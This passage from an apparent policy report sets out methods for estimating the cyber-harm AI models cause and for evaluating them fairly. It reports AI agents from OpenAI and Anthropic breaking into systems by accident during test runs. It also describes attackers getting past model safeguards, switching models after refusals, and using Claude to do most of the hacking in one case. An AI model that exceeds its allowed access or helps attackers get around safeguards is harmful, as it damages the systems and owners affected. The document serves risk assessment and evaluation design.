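Even a well-studied input, such as losses, can be highly uncertain. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) wrote *Global Cybercrime Damages* to give AI risk assessments a baseline. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* summarises the result as about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes roughly $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses and $100 billion in extra spending on defence. The report has not been formally peer reviewed.

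Cybercrime Magazine's *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats a prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025, 21 times as much. That figure also includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations, so part of the difference comes from how losses are defined. At the low end, Anterola and colleagues cite $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 from 859,532 complaints, or about $19,300 per complaint, but many victims never report a crime.

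If the $500 billion estimate is right, $1 billion of extra harm would be a 0.2% increase. Yearly totals are too uncertain to show an increase that small, let alone which model caused it, so evaluators need evidence about individual attacks.

| Input | Best evidence so far | How weak it is |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year | Very weak: covers one company and only the misuse it detected |
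| Models they can obtain | Threat reports and logs from attackers' own machines | Fair for public closed models, weak for downloaded ones because investigators rarely see them |
| Attempts per attacker | Unit 42's attacker targeted more than 460 systems by hand | Very weak: one person, who may not be typical |
| Chance of success | Tests by AISI and CAISI | Good for ranking models, poor for predicting real attacks because nobody defends the test networks |
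| Effect of safeguards | Ten flags in over 1,000 sessions in the OALABS case | Weak: one attacker, using older models |
| Loss per success | Lukosiute and colleagues on total losses, the FBI on reported ones | Weak: a tenfold range for the total, and no breakdown by model |
| Harm that defenders prevent | Anthropic's count of patched open-source flaws | Very weak: counts patches, not prevented attacks |
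| Switching between models | An attacker in Talos' study changed models after a refusal | Very weak: a few anecdotes |

The evidence is strongest on what models can do in tests and weakest on how many attackers there are and what they do when they lose a tool. The worked example is very sensitive to the last two, so another benchmark would improve the estimate less than, for instance, a study of what people do after a developer bans their accounts. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable closed models to infer how people misuse downloaded ones. That is a sensible start, but attackers who choose to run their own models may behave differently.

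With inputs this weak, a single total would be misleading. It would be more useful to publish a range and say which assumption would reverse the ranking. In the example, the ranking would reverse if the restricted model reached more than 250 attackers, or caused losses more than 20.2 times as large per success. People who disagree about the total may still agree on whether either is plausible.

### What the recorded cases have in common

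Although the recorded attacks differ greatly, attackers mostly used models that were already easy to obtain, and several used more than one. This supports treating models as substitutes. Many attackers also got access through stolen keys or accounts, so a model's official release terms are a poor guide to who can use it.

In most of the cases, the model did work that a skilled person could have done more slowly, so at least part of the gain came from more attempts and less labour. An estimate that counts only new kinds of attack would leave out much of this harm.

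The attackers differ most in skill and purpose. The OALABS attacker doesn't seem to have earned anything, while the state-backed groups wanted particular information. An average loss per success would describe neither very well, so it makes sense to calculate the risk from each group separately.

The attacks also differ in how much the model contributed. Claude did nearly all of the hacking in the OALABS case, whereas the attacker in the Unit 42 case succeeded only with manual work. Counting every attack "involving AI" as harm caused by AI would therefore exaggerate the model's contribution in the Unit 42 case.

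The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents don't fit the formula, because no attacker chose the model. They need a separate term, the number of test runs multiplied by the chance of an accident per run and the average loss per accident. At the rate Anthropic found in its review, a million similar runs would produce about 43 break-ins. The rate should fall as companies secure their test environments, but more capable agents could do more damage per accident.

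### How to test models fairly

Better tests can make comparisons between models more reliable, but they can't show how many attackers there are.

#### Equal budgets and enough runs

AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, which is fair for comparing ability. But at the prices AISI compared, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for $85, the cost of one Opus 4.5 run. If each run had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed 76% of the time. Repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the real figure would be lower. A fair test should report results for both equal tokens and equal money, with the same time limit.

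The evaluation should also test each model at several token budgets, because a model that fails at one may succeed at a larger one. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

Evaluators should run every model with the same surrounding software, then run each with the best software available for it. The first comparison isolates the effect of the model, and the second uses a setup closer to what a capable attacker would have.

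Ten runs per model are too few for most comparisons. An evaluator needs about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one. At $85 a run, that would cost $3,400 per model, which is cheap for a government agency.

Small samples also cause problems when evaluators set thresholds. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks on "The Last Ones" is distinguishable from zero. They use the lower limit of a confidence interval so that one lucky run won't trigger the safeguards. But the lower limit of the interval they chose is above zero after even one success in ten runs, at about 0.25%. Requiring a lower limit of at least 5% would take three successes in ten. The early version of Mythos Preview would have met that requirement, while Kimi K3, with one success, would not. The researchers are right that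 evaluators should fix the budget, the software and the number of runs in advance.

#### Safeguards on and off

Evaluators should test closed models with and without their safeguards. Suppose a closed model succeeds in 60% of attacks without safeguards, but attackers get past the safeguards only 20% of the time. It then succeeds in 12% of attacks overall, less than an open-weight model that succeeds in 25%. Publishing only the results without safeguards would wrongly make the closed model look like the greater risk.

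For open-weight models, evaluators should test both the original version and the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could produce. Tse and colleagues consider the second test more important for deciding whether to release a model, and they recommend giving auditors full access to the weights.

For restricted models, evaluators also need to test the restriction, because testing the model alone can't show how well access is controlled. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need to see, including how often identity checks admit the wrong person, how often attackers take over accounts, and how well the company protects the weights.

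#### Combinations of models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests open-weight and closed models side by side to compare them. An attacker can also combine models, so evaluators should test the most capable open-weight models in pairs, as well as an open-weight model with brief access to a closed one.

Unlike in Lebovic's test, a pair of models should have the same total budget as a single model, and the attacking system should choose between the two during the run instead of taking the better result afterwards.

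#### Cost per success

Dividing the computing cost of an attempt, *c*, by its chance of success, *p*, leaves out human time. If a person also spends *t* hours on each attempt at an hourly cost of *w*, the average cost per success is

(*c* + *wt*) ÷ *p*

Including human time can shrink the price gap between models. If each range run also needed an hour of human work worth $50, the totals would be about $135 for Opus 4.5 and $51 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the ratio would fall from 71 to 2.6. DeepSeek's lower success rate would then matter much more than its price advantage. For attacks that run without supervision, DeepSeek would keep almost all of that advantage.

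Attackers also risk being detected. On a range with active defenders, evaluators could stop a run as soon as the defenders would have locked the attacker out, and count it as a failure. This would show whether a model that is cheap to run but needs many attempts is still useful against a company that monitors its network.

#### Repetition after each major release

Evaluators should repeat the tests whenever a leading developer releases a new model. Tse and colleagues would also require new tests after significant changes to a model's training data, post-training, design, tools or type of release. The release of a new free attack program could also justify retesting, because it can suddenly make existing models more dangerous.

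Each round of testing should include some old tasks, to keep the results comparable, and some recent ones that the models can't have seen in training. Evaluators should also recalculate the harm estimate, since a new model can change how much every other model contributes to the harm.

Suppose we add a third open-weight model to the original example, and it gives each attacker four successes a year. The total rises from 2,030 to 4,010. The restricted model now adds only 10 successes instead of 30, because its users have a better open-weight alternative. Restricting it prevents 990 successes instead of 2,970, even though neither the model nor the number of people with access has changed.
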